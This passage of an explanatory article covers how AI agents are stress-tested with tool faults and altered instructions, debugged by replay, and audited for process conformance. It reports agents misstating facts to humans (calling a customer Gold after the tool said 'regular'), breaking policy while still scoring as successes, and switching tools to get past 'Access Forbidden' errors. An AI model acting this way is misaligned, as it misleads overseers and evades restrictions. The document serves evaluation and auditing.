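P(at least one fault)  = 1 − 0.17 = 0.83
```

With a 20% chance of a fault at each of eight steps, 83% of runs contain a fault, and the average run contains 1.6. But random faults mostly test whether the agent retries. If it makes up to three attempts at each step, all three fail only 0.8% of the time (0.2³), so only about 6% of runs include a step that fails on every attempt. Random faults are also inefficient for testing one particular step, since the bank would need about 150 runs to see 30 in which the first search for Pendrick Holdings fails.

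*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolMaze, a benchmark that specifies which tool fails in each task and exactly what it returns, so every model gets the same false result or error message. If several tools can do the same job, ToolMaze breaks whichever one the agent tries first.

For the bank, a reasonable procedure is to pick one tool and one fault, run the same customers several times with and without it, and look at the recorded decisions. The runs without the fault are necessary because the agent sometimes fails anyway. The tester should also count how many runs reached the fault:

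```
recovery rate = runs that recovered / runs that met the fault
```

An agent that never searches for Pendrick Holdings can't encounter a fault in that search. If the tester calculated the success rate over all runs and counted every run without a visible problem as a success, skipping the check would make the agent look robust. The sample size is the number of runs that encountered the fault, so the usual limits on small samples apply to that number.

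A timeout on `record_decision` needs two tests, one in which the tool does nothing and one in which it records the decision but the agent still gets an error. Only the second shows whether the agent checks for an existing record before retrying.

### How well agents recover from tool faults

Gupta ran two agent designs on 20 short tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and shopping. With a medium level of faults, a ReAct agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults. Reflexion, which also has the agent write reflections on its failures, recovered from 35 of 52. Gupta concludes that ReAct, the simpler design, is more robust, but a difference of this size would arise by chance about one time in eight.

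The comparison of fault types is similarly uncertain. The agents completed 98.75% of runs when the only faults were timeouts and 93.75% when the only faults were rate limits. Gupta reports that agents tended to abandon a task after a rate limit when they should have waited and tried again. That is plausible, but each figure comes from 80 runs, so the gap is only four runs. As *Beyond pass@1* (2026) points out, the benchmark covers only two models and short tasks. Both models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, are now old, so ReliabilityBench is more useful today for its method than for its scores.

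ToolMaze is larger and more recent. Zhu and colleagues built 400 tasks from 270 simulated tools and gave them to nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each task ran once without a fault and once with each of four kinds of fault. An agent counted as having recovered if it retried successfully, found another valid route, or stopped when no route existed. When the prompt warned that tools might fail, the average recovery rates were:

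| | Fault clears after one call | Fault persists |
|---|---|---|
| Error message | 81% | 38% |
| Bad data, no error message | 28% | 18% |

The top left figure fits the Princeton finding that models cope better with tool faults than with rewording, since most of the faults in that study were brief errors. The other three figures are much worse. The bad data in ToolMaze was also detectable, because it contained contradictions, missing fields or impossible values. A stale but plausible "no matches" result would presumably be even harder for an agent to handle.

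The warning helped some models much more than others. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 71% of tasks without faults but only 7% when a tool returned bad data once. Warning it in the prompt that tools could return unexpected data, and that it should consider whether the values made sense, raised the 7% to 43%. GLM-5.1 improved less, from 8% to 15%. Part of the weakness therefore comes from what the ordinary instructions leave out. But the researchers describe using the warning only in runs with faults, so the results don't show how often a warned agent would reject good data. At the bank, a false alarm would take someone in compliance a few minutes to deal with, and a missed fault could do far more harm, so the warning is probably worth including.

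Agents recovered best when they could replace the broken tool with a single equivalent. They did worse when many routes interacted, or when there was only one route and the right response to a lasting fault was to stop. The bank's check has only one route because compliance has not approved a substitute for the current sanctions list.

An agent can score highly on ToolMaze and still behave in ways a bank wouldn't want. The persistent errors include "Access Forbidden", "Account Suspended" and "Unavailable For Legal Reasons", and an agent that switches to an equivalent tool after one of these counts as having recovered. In many organisations, switching tools at that point would be getting around a restriction.

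Zhu and colleagues also argue that larger models won't solve the problem by themselves. Across the six models with published weights, a tenfold increase in size went with a gain of 17.9 percentage points in ordinary task success but only 4.9 points in recovery. The exact ratio between these gains means little, because there are only six models and they come from several companies and differ in much more than size. Still, recovery improved more slowly, which is a reason to test it separately.

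### Altered instructions and tool descriptions

In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) altered four inputs that an agent works from: the user's request, the written procedure, the notes or conversation carried over from earlier, and the descriptions of the tools. In each, they removed something necessary, added something irrelevant or introduced an error, which gives 12 kinds of alteration. One model wrote the alterations, and another checked that each task kept its goal and could still be solved. Where necessary information was missing, a simulated user would supply it if the agent asked.

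Ten models attempted 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, once in the original form and once with each kind of alteration. APEX-Agents consists of professional work in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and Toolathlon of jobs that use several software applications. The average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents, a relative loss of 21.8%, and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon, a loss of 26.4%. The table lists each model's relative loss beside its score on a general index of capability:

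| Model | Capability index | Loss on APEX-Agents | Loss on Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 15.8% | 11.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 5.7% | 12.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 60 | 2.5% | 28.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 58 | 43.1% | 40.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 4.4% | 24.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 53 | 27.4% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52 | 46.6% | 23.6% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 45 | 14.1% | 31.7% |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 42 | 15.5% | 48.1% |
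| GLM-5.1 | 41 | 40.5% | 22.1% |

More capable models tended to lose less, but the link was weak and could be due to chance. The two DeepSeek models are one point apart on the index, yet one lost ten times as much as the other on APEX-Agents. A model's rank on one benchmark was also almost no guide to its rank on the other. Xu and colleagues conclude that anyone who needs a robust agent should measure robustness on the work the agent will do.

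The individual figures are rough because each model attempted each original task only once. On Toolathlon, two of the models each completed just four of the 25 original tasks, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 5% to 36%, so their measured relative losses could be far off. The overall decline is much better supported, because all ten models did worse on both benchmarks.

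The most harmful alteration depended on the kind of work. In the five models with detailed results, incorrect procedures did the most harm on APEX-Agents, but only slightly more than several other changes to procedures and additions of irrelevant material. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request did far more harm than any other alteration. The bank's customer check follows a set procedure, so its tester might start by leaving an obsolete rule in the instructions beside the current one.

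Changes to the tools had a less obvious pattern. For one model, Hunyuan-3-High, the researchers compared four kinds of edit:

| Edit | Runs | Fall in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite a tool's description | 19 | 21.1 points |
| Remove one of the options a tool accepts | 6 | 16.7 points |
| Remove a tool | 19 | 5.3 points |
| Add a tool that doesn't exist | 23 | 4.3 points |

One rewritten description falsely claimed that a file-reading tool could open only certain types of file. The tool still worked, so the agent could discover the error only by trying another type. Removing a tool is a bigger change but easier for the agent to notice. This explanation is convincing, but it rests on small numbers. The 21.1-point drop is a net loss of four successes in 19 runs, and the 5.3-point drop is a loss of one.

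Even when it succeeded, Hunyuan-3-High used 73% more tokens per run on average with altered inputs, and its successes per million tokens fell by 44%. Median token use barely changed, so a few very long runs account for the increase. A limit on rounds would contain the increase, but it would also end some runs that would eventually have succeeded.

Xu and colleagues then read the traces of 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered task after succeeding on the original. In 27, the agent never wrote that anything might be wrong. In two it expressed a passing doubt, and in one it stated the problem clearly but gave up without asking the user. The agent did not suspect in any of the runs that someone had altered its instructions, context or tools. In 13 runs, its first visible error was to accept a corrupted value and carry it forward.

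Another case from APEX-Agents shows how a small omission can do this. The agent had to calculate how much value an acquisition would add:

```
correct:   (17.1 − 4.5) × 466 = 5,871.6
reported:          4.5  × 466 = 2,097.0
```

The alteration removed the figure 17.1 from the notes the agent received, but the figure still appeared twice in a slide deck the agent could read. The request told the agent to hold the buyer's multiples constant, which should have shown that a number was missing. The agent dismissed that instruction as irrelevant, searched the deck only for the figure 466, and reported what the company would cost instead of the value it would add.

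The audit shows what this model's failures look like, but not how often agents question bad inputs, because it deliberately left out runs in which the agent noticed the alteration and recovered. Some of the 30 audited runs might have failed even without an alteration, because the comparison was with a single successful run. The audit also covers little of the model's loss on APEX-Agents. Only 10 of the audited failures came from that benchmark, where the average score fell from 88 to 47 over 300 altered runs, equivalent to about 123 lost successes.

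### Steps that spoil later ones

The wrong company number in the bank example is what safety engineers call a latent failure, an error that stays hidden until later events reveal its effects. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tested for such errors in a simulated kitchen. Six models wrote complete plans for 100 recipes, and software carried out each plan while tracking details such as contamination. If a plan slices raw chicken and then uses the same unwashed board for salad, every action succeeds, but the salad is unsafe. The failure is also irreversible, because no later step can make the salad safe. By contrast, an immediate failure, such as trying to chop without holding a knife, blocks the action straight away.

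No model produced an error-free plan for more than 17% of the recipes, and between 29% and 56% of each model's plans contained a latent failure. With GPT-5.4, Lu and colleagues compared several ways of planning, including these three:

| Method | Immediate failures per plan | Latent failures per plan | Error-free plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the whole plan first | 1.75 | 1.11 | 13% |
| Act step by step with feedback (ReAct) | 0.06 | 1.98 | 10% |
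| Write the whole plan, predicting each action's effects | 0.47 | 0.34 | 54% |

Feedback almost eliminated the immediate failures because the software reported them and the agent could correct its next step. The software gave no warning of latent failures, and these became more common. The researchers suggest that the agent had more chances to cause them because it took extra actions while correcting itself. A tester who watched only for error messages would have preferred the step-by-step agent, though it produced the fewest error-free plans of the three.

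The third method prompted the model to predict how each action would change the kitchen, check for hazards and revise the action if necessary. When the two main parts were tested separately, tracking the kitchen's state reduced only immediate failures, while checking for hazards halved latent ones. The model probably had the information that raw chicken contaminates a board but didn't use it until prompted to.

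A similar instruction might get the bank's agent to compare the company number with the original before each call. It would help less with the outdated sanctions list, because the agent can't work out from general knowledge about searches when that list was last updated.

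## Finding the step where a run went wrong

Suppose the bank discovers that its agent approved Ostrel Tools without searching for either company, and a developer has to find out why. If the program had made this mistake, the developer could rerun C-1042, see the same searches missing and correct the faulty line. This works because the same input reproduces the failure, a particular line causes it, and correcting that line leaves the rest of the program unchanged.

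The agent may make all three searches the next time it runs on C-1042. No line of code set the names, and rewriting the instructions can affect every step for every customer. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that the cause may also lie many steps before the visible failure, whereas a conventional program throws an exception at the point where it fails.

The developer can still look for the cause, but only by experiment, which means recording the run, replaying it, comparing it with a good run, changing one thing, and rerunning it many times.

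### Recording and replaying

A list of tool calls and results is not enough to repeat a run. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) says the record should also identify the model, the prompt, the tool definitions, the code that extracts tool calls from the model's text, the stopping rule, and the state of the environment, which here includes the contents of the register that day. It should include the settings the harness sent to the provider, which can differ from the ones the developer requested. A random seed is worth recording, but it doesn't guarantee a repeat.

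In a full replay, the harness runs again while the recording supplies every model output and tool result. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a system that reproduced six recorded incidents identically 20 times this way, without calling a model. The incidents used a simulated model, so the experiment tested the replay mechanism but not how well it works with a real provider. Because a full replay reproduces the run exactly, the developer can stop it at the fourth step and read the whole prompt the model received there before it went on to approve Ostrel Tools.

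Chronicle can also replay part of a run and execute the rest with new code. In one of the incidents, a customer wanted to trade about $1,000 worth of shares, but the agent passed 1,000 as the number of shares, and the tool sold about $190,000 worth. The test replays the agent's bad call and runs the current version of the tool on it. The test failed with the original tool and passed once the tool limited the value of a trade. If the test had also replayed the tool's old result, it would have failed whether or not anyone had fixed the tool.

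Replay cannot show what the agent would have done under a different prompt. If the developer changes "nobody involved" to "no person or company involved", the recorded outputs are still responses to the old wording. The instruction is in the prompt at every step, so the model has to run live from the beginning. It may then request searches that aren't in the recording, so the test needs a rule for handling them. A simulated sanctions list that can answer any search is safer than saved answers.

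Restarting a run from the middle is also easy to get wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved the state of a test environment at 24 points and restored each saved state five times. Tools failed at random, and a fixed program replaced the model. The five copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 points when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool would fail. Saving that position too made every copy match the original. Developers should therefore check replays against the original run, since comparing replays only with one another can miss this kind of error.

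### Changing one thing

The next step is to find where the bad run first differs from a good one. If the good run searched for Ana Moss, Ostrel Tools and Pendrick Holdings in that order, the two runs match for three calls and differ at the fourth, where the bad run approves. If the good run searched for Ostrel Tools first, they differ at the third call, although the order of the searches is harmless. Runs of the same task often differ early for unimportant reasons, so it helps to compare the bad run with several good ones.

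The comparison shows where the runs differ but not why. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that nobody can tell a cause from a coincidence by reading a finished trace. They say a claim about the cause needs an experiment in which the developer restores the run at some point, changes only the suspected cause, and continues. The developer might correct an earlier mistake in the history, or keep a sentence's wording but attribute it to a tool instead of the agent. If the mistake also changed something outside the prompt, such as the bank's records, correcting only the text puts the agent in a situation that could never have arisen.

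The simplest experiment changes nothing except chance. In Shah (2026), *Causal Agent Replay*, the software keeps the steps before a chosen point, has the model choose again from there, and carries on to the end, many times over. Suppose the agent had written "one person to check: Ana Moss" after reading the list of owners. With invented numbers, 100 reruns from each point might give:

| Rerun from | Runs that again approve without all the searches |
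|---|---|
| The registration look-up | 32 |
| The written note | 30 |
| The search for Ana Moss | 100 |
| The decision | 100 |

The agent was already certain to approve by the time it reached the approval step, although that step looks like the mistake in the trace. Rerunning from the registration look-up also changes the outcome, but only because the agent may then write a different note. Shah therefore picks the latest step from which rerunning still changes the outcome, which here is the note.

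Some runs fail only when two steps both go wrong. Redoing either step rescues the run, so each looks fully responsible and the blame adds up to 200%. Shah divides the blame using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages a step's effect over every combination of other steps held fixed or redone. In an artificial test where two steps shared the blame equally, it gave them 0.44 and 0.45, and an irrelevant third step roughly zero. Shah validated the method only on artificial examples like this, where the right answer was known.

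### How many reruns a repair needs

Suppose the fault occurs in 40% of runs. The developer rewrites the instruction, reruns the case once, and sees all three searches. An unchanged agent would also have passed 60% of the time. If the developer thought beforehand that the edit was equally likely to have halved the failure rate or done nothing, one success barely changes that:

```
P(edit worked | one success) = 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.57
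```

The number of runs needed on each side, before and after the edit, follows from a standard formula that also appears in *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing new versions of agents:

```
n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

z₁ = 1.96   (5% chance of a false alarm, two-sided)
z₂ = 0.84   (80% chance of detecting a real change, the test's "power")

n = 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.16) / 0.04 ≈ 79
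```

So it takes about 80 runs with each version to tell a 40% failure rate from 20%. *AgentAssay* looks only for a change in one direction, which reduces the number to 62, while Fisher's exact test needs about 90. Smaller improvements are much more expensive to detect:

| Failure rate before and after | Runs of each version |
|---|---|
| 40% and 10% | 29 |
| 40% and 20% | 79 |
| 20% and 10% | 197 |
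| 40% and 30% | 354 |
| 10% and 5% | 432 |

Replaying the start of the run can save some of this work. In the earlier example with invented probabilities, the faulty Ostrel trace had a 20% chance from the beginning, but a 40% chance after the first three calls. If an edit halves the rate in both cases, the developer needs 79 short runs from the fourth step instead of 197 full ones. The new wording might also have changed the first three calls, so a repair that passes this quick screening still needs a test from the beginning.

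Some methods for finding the cause also count lucky reruns as repairs. *CausalFlow* (2026) tries several suggested corrections to a step and counts the step as responsible if any of them leads to success. If a rerun from that point would succeed 20% of the time anyway, five useless corrections will produce at least one success 67% of the time.

*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much chance affects reruns, using 536 web tasks that multi-agent systems had failed. Rerunning a task from the start reproduced the same failure only 68% of the time, even at temperature zero. Replaying the recorded start and running only the rest live raised this to 81%. Yet the best of three methods that restarted the whole task solved just 6.9% of the tasks (37) within three attempts, so when the original failure disappeared, a different one had usually replaced it. Correcting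 the run at one suspicious step, with everything before it held fixed, solved 20.2% (108) in a single attempt. That difference is far too large to be chance, but any one of the 108 tasks could still have been solved by luck.

### Repairs that break other cases

A sentence added for Ostrel Tools also goes into the prompt for every other customer. Suppose the developer adds "search for every company connected with the customer". For Ostrel, the agent then runs the two missing searches. But for a customer with eight corporate shareholders, the extra searches could again exceed the limit on rounds. If the register names a company's accountants, the agent may search for them too, and refer the customer because of a match unrelated to its ownership.

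A regression test checks that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. The bank's test cases should include the failed case, plenty of ordinary customers, customers the agent ought to refer, and cases where the new sentence might apply by accident. The test should check which names the agent searched, what it decided and how many calls it made, since a test that checked only the decision would have passed the original Ostrel run.

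If the developer compares 40 cases separately, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, an average of two will seem to have changed even if the edit did nothing. It is better to make one comparison across all the cases and rerun the suspicious ones. It also helps to decide beforehand how large a drop would matter, as *AgentAssay* does, because with enough runs even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant.

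Recorded incidents make good regression tests for the code around the model, but each covers very little. Chawla and Koul made 192 small changes to their repaired tools to see which ones the tests would catch. The tests caught all 51 changes that let the recorded unsafe action through. Another 110 made no difference on the recorded input, so no test built from those recordings could have caught them, even if they would have caused problems on other inputs.

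### Which step counts as the cause

An agent often makes several mistakes in one run, and the earliest may not matter. If it misspells a name in a search, notices and searches again, that mistake is harmless. Researchers usually look for the decisive step instead. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the earliest mistake whose correction would turn the failure into a success.

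Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, describe a run in which agents had to count the films that appeared in two top-ten lists. At step 12, one agent retrieved a table that correctly ranked *Demon Slayer* tenth. At step 16, another agent replaced it with the eleventh film. This was the decisive step, although the wrong answer, five instead of six, appeared at step 19. Judging each step separately makes the decisive step harder to find, because later steps inherit the mistake and can look worse than the step that made it. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) calls this downstream contamination.

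Definitions of the cause can also conflict. Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest mistake whose correction would save the run, whereas Shah chooses the last point at which the agent could still have saved it. If the agent had a fair chance to recheck the table at step 19, Shah would choose that step instead. Zhang and colleagues' definition is more useful for preventing the mistake, and Shah's for deciding where to put a final check. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses this kind of ambiguity by keeping several experts' answers and reasons instead of giving each run one label.

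### Having a model find the step

Reading traces is slow. Zhang and colleagues collected 184 logs of failed runs from 127 systems of cooperating agents, and three experts spent about 84 hours finding the decisive steps, or 27 minutes per log. The experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the same job, the best method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time but the exact step only 14.2% of the time. Random guessing would have found the step about 12% of the time.

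*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) sets a broader task, in which a model has to find and classify every error in a trace, whether or not it was decisive. The 148 traces contain 841 errors. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, correctly located and classified 18% of the errors in web research and 5% in software repair. Accuracy fell as traces got longer, and some models couldn't process the software traces at all.

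Results have improved a lot since then, though they depend heavily on the collection of logs:

| Method | Logs | Exact step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, best of three methods (2025) | Who&When, the 184 logs above | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, simple prompt | Who&When, short logs | 52.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, simple prompt | Who&When, long logs | 35.7% |
| DeFA with GLM-5.2 | Who&When, all logs | 52.7% |
| DeFA with GLM-5.2 | Who&When Pro, 300 text logs | 80.3% |
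| RCTA with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | LongRCA Bench | 24.1% |

The GPT-5.6 figures come from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). These figures are rough because, judging by the percentages, they are based on only 63 short logs and 28 long ones. Claude Opus 4.8 did slightly better than GPT-5.6 on the long logs, at 39.3%.

DeFA first maps which earlier results each step used. It then marks the steps that may have broken a task requirement and traces where each problem came from and what it affected. Finally, a model chooses the decisive step. With GLM-5.2, DeFA beat the best competing method on Who&When by about nine percentage points.

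The 80.3% is less impressive than it looks. *Who&When Pro* creates failures by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then inserting a single error. This makes the labels dependable, but one mistake in an otherwise good run is easy to spot. When GLM-5.2 read each log in one go, it found the faulty step 69.7% of the time on *Who&When Pro* and 17.9% of the time on *Who&When*.

The last row of the table is probably closest to debugging a long run. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 naturally occurring failures from runs with a median length of 145 steps. In one, an agent planning a trip recorded a nightly room price as the total for two nights. Several later checks missed the mistake, including one that corrected another part of the budget. The best existing method found the exact step where the run went wrong 13.2% of the time. The paper's own method,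 RCTA, checks whether an earlier instruction already contained the error, and reached 24.1%, or 37.4% if an answer within five steps counts. But when two people labelled the same run independently, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time and were more than 20 steps apart in 38.1% of cases. Low scores on this benchmark therefore partly reflect how unclear the right answer is.

A model's internal activity may also contain more information about the faulty step than its answers do. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of Qwen 7B, and it found the step in 47.6% of the short logs, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt. They conclude that the model "knows" the step but doesn't give it in its answers. However, the classifier was trained on labelled examples that the prompted model had not seen, so it may partly have learned where the experts tended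 to put the blame. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that models' raw internal activity separates faulty steps from others only to a limited extent.

For the bank, a tool that is right about half the time can suggest where to start looking. The developer would still have to rerun the agent from that step to confirm the suggestion.

### State machines learned from traces

Comparing many runs can reveal patterns that one trace can't. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez et al., 2026) turned traces from 12 public datasets into finite-state machines, which are diagrams of states and the permitted moves between them. The method creates a starting state and one state for each kind of action, draws an arrow wherever one action followed another, and drops most arrows that occur only once. The machines had between 7 and 43 states and could follow at least 99.7% of the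 steps in new runs on each of the datasets with real traces and known outcomes. They rejected nearly all traces whose steps the researchers had shuffled.

Agents are quite regular in the kinds of action they take, but far from fixed. Knowing the previous action removed 51% to 68% of the uncertainty about the next one. When the researchers gave GPT-4.1 mini the machine's probabilities, it correctly predicted the next action 46% to 81% of the time on real traces. The small number of states is not evidence that agents are simple, because the method always produces few states for an agent with few kinds of action.

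The bank's machine would have five states: start, registration, owners, search and decision. It would accept the faulty Ostrel run, because a search can lead either to another search or to a decision in good runs as well. Scoring how surprising each move is wouldn't help either. If every good run makes three searches, then

```
P(search → search)   = 2/3     surprise = log₂(3/2) = 0.58 bits
P(search → decision) = 1/3     surprise = log₂(3)   = 1.58 bits

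good run:    (0.58 + 0.58 + 1.58) / 6 steps = 0.46 bits per step
faulty run:   1.58 / 4 steps                = 0.40 bits per step
```

and the faulty run looks more normal than the good one. Counting how often a run visits each state would catch the fault, since this run visited the search state once instead of three times.

Cho and colleagues similarly found that whether a machine could follow a run was useless for predicting failure. They got much better predictions by combining the surprise scores with details such as the number of visits to each state, the length of messages and the rate of errors. They measured the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a failed run gets a higher risk score than a successful one, where guessing gives 0.5. The best result was 0.94, for telephone support tasks, and software repair scored 0.80.

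Predicting failure while a run is still going is harder. A simple monitor for software repair raised its alarms about a third of the way through a run, on average. Of those alarms, 86% were correct, but 84% of all runs failed, so flagging every run would have been almost as precise. A quarter of the way through, the AUROC was 0.66, where 0.5 is chance.

Cho and colleagues also suggest that the harness, tools and tasks shape an agent's pattern of actions more than the model does. A single machine built from the traces of four models followed each model's runs perfectly, but this is weak evidence because the machine already contains nearly all of their moves. The separate machines built for each model are better evidence, since they shared most of their frequent moves. A failure predictor trained on one model also worked fairly well on another, with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.88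 on the model it was trained on. If the pattern holds beyond these three sets of customer-service tasks, a bank could keep much of its monitoring when it changes its model, but would have to rebuild it when it changes its tools.

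## Checking that the prescribed process was followed

Unlike a developer debugging the Ostrel case, an auditor usually starts without knowing whether anything went wrong. The auditor has a year of approvals, most of them probably correct, and has to determine whether the agent made the required checks before each one.

This takes a reference process to compare the runs with, a complete record of each run, assurance that the record is authentic, and grounds for expecting future runs to resemble the ones examined. The bank's program supplies all of these cheaply, and its agent doesn't:

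| | Program | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reference process | The code in use that day | A paragraph of prose, which someone must turn into rules |
| Complete record | The company number and the tools' results; the code determines the rest | Every prompt, call and result, and the versions of the model and tools |
| Authentic record | Rerunning the code on the recorded results must give the recorded decision | A rerun can differ from the original, so it can't expose a forged entry |
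| Future runs | The same code will take the same path for the same results | A statistical estimate, valid until the model, prompt or tools change |

If someone changed a referral to an approval in the program's log, the auditor could detect the change by rerunning the code on the recorded results, which would produce a referral. This test would miss a forger who also altered the results. An agent, however, could have made almost any sequence of calls, so an invented trace can look as plausible as a real one.

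Reading the program's code once is enough to check how it will handle next year's customers too, though it wouldn't expose a faulty setting inside the search tool, like Starling's. If 300 of the agent's traces are clean, its failure rate is probably below 1%, but at a bank that takes on 50,000 customers a year, that could still mean up to 500 approvals without a full check. Past cases are easier to check, because software can go through every stored trace.

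### A conformance check

Comparing a run with the prescribed process is called conformance checking. The bank first has to settle what its paragraph means. Suppose it decides that before any approval the agent must find an active registration, look up the owners, and get a clear search for the company and for every owner with more than 25%. The order doesn't matter as long as all of this comes before the decision. As code:

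```python
def audit_approval(trace, number):
    calls = [c for c in trace[:-1] if c.succeeded]   # all calls before the approval
    company = find_result(calls, "get_registration", number)
    owners = find_result(calls, "get_owners", number)

    if company is None or company.status != "active":
        return ["no active registration"]
    if not owners:
        return ["no owners"]

    required = {company.name} | {o.name for o in owners if o.share > 25}
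    clear = {c.args["name"] for c in calls
             if c.tool == "search_sanctions" and not c.result}
    return ["no clear search for " + n for n in sorted(required - clear)]
```

The helper `find_result` returns what a tool reported about this company, or nothing if the agent never called it. An empty list at the end means that the run conformed. Here are three runs on Ostrel Tools, assuming that none of the names is under sanctions and approval is the right decision:

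```
Run A: get_registration, get_owners, search Ostrel Tools Ltd,
       search Ana Moss, search Pendrick Holdings Ltd, approve
Run B: get_owners, get_registration, search Pendrick Holdings Ltd,
       search Ana Moss, search Ostrel Tools Ltd, approve
Run C: get_registration, get_owners, approve
```

| Test | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the decision correct? | Pass | Pass | Pass |
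| Same tools in the same order as the program? | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Tool-sequence similarity to run A | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Conformance check | Pass | Pass | Fail: three searches missing |

All three runs pass a test of the final answer. Run C's answer was ungrounded, meaning it was correct but the run skipped steps that were supposed to produce it. Requiring the program's exact order catches run C but also rejects run B, which did nothing wrong. A looser similarity threshold doesn't help, because the original Ostrel run also scores 0.67. An auditor who wants to measure adherence, the degree to which a run carried out the prescribed steps, can count the steps completed before the decision. Runs A and B completed all five, and run C completed two.

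To write this check, the bank had to make most of the decisions encoded in the program, such as whose names to search and what counts as clear. The agent is still free to decide anything the rules don't cover. For example, it passes even if it also looks up who owns Pendrick Holdings.

The check would wrongly flag a search for "Moss, Ana" as missing, and it doesn't work for referrals, which may rightly end early. It detects only missing steps, so it would pass a run that also looked up the owners of an unrelated customer.

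*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) offers a way to write such rules with less work. Its software drafts a contract from an agent's run of the task, listing what the agent must check and what it may not use. Like the bank's rules, the contract doesn't prescribe a particular path. A person must then correct the draft, because one based on the original Ostrel run would require one search. For this reason, Flynt recommends drafting from a representative set of runs.

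### How many successes hide a violation

Benchmarks that mark only the result give full credit to runs like C. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured how often successful runs break rules on the way, and they call such runs corrupt successes. Their method, procedure-aware evaluation, separates an agent's actions into reading data, changing data and sending messages. It then makes four comparisons:

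| Comparison | Example of a violation |
|---|---|
| Actions against the rules | Changed a flight's destination, which the airline's policy forbids |
| Statements about the rules against the rules | Invented a 48-hour window for free cancellation |
| Statements of fact against tool results | Gave an 11 pm departure as 5 pm |
| Statements about actions against actions | Agreed to transfer a customer to a person, then didn't |

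The full evaluation covers task success, efficiency, quality of service and procedural integrity, the collective name for the four comparisons. A success counts as clean only if the agent passes all four comparisons, respects the customer's wishes and answers every question. The success score of 0 or 1 is multiplied by six other scores of 0 or 1, so a single violation makes the result 0.

Cao and colleagues applied this to the airline and online-shop tasks in τ-bench, with four runs per task. GPT-4.1 simulated the customers, and GPT-5 judged the transcripts with access to the policy and the expected outcome.

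| Model and tasks | Success | Clean success | Successes hiding a violation | pass^4 | Clean pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, shop | 79% | 58% | 27% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, shop | 61% | 27% | 56% | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Mistral-Large-3, shop | 68% | 16% | 76% | 0.46 | 0.03 |
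| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% | 0.18 | 0.02 |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes contained at least one hidden violation, and no model completed more than 24% of the tasks cleanly in all four runs. On the shop tasks, Mistral succeeded more often than Kimi but had fewer clean successes. Good service didn't reliably indicate integrity either, since Mistral answered the customer's questions in 99% of airline runs but reported the data accurately in only 45%.

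In one airline case, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation for a delay. GPT-5 looked up the account, and the tool returned "regular". The agent still handed the case to a human with a summary describing the customer as a Gold member. The benchmark counted this as a success because the agent had looked up the account and left the database unchanged.

Many of the violations, like this one, are false statements rather than skipped or forbidden steps. In the airline tasks, the agent took or offered an action that broke policy in 13 of GPT-5's 32 corrupt successes, 14 of Kimi's 36 and 23 of Mistral's 63. That is about 11%, 15% and 29% of all successful airline runs. These figures are closer to what the bank's auditor wants to know than the headline range is, though they include minor violations such as transferring a customer unnecessarily.

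The researchers read all 131 airline cases that GPT-5 had flagged and confirmed 124 of them. This is good evidence that GPT-5 raised few false alarms, but it doesn't show how many violations GPT-5 missed, including in its own runs. The scoring also gives the same weight to a misquoted fare as to an unauthorised refund.

The benchmark caused some odd results. In one run, GPT-5 correctly refused to change a ticket and offered a new booking, which the policy allowed. The simulated customer accepted and ended the conversation in the same message, so GPT-5 had no chance to make the booking. The run counted as a success only because the booking was never made, since the scoring would have marked any change to the database as a failure.

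### Scoring what the agent did

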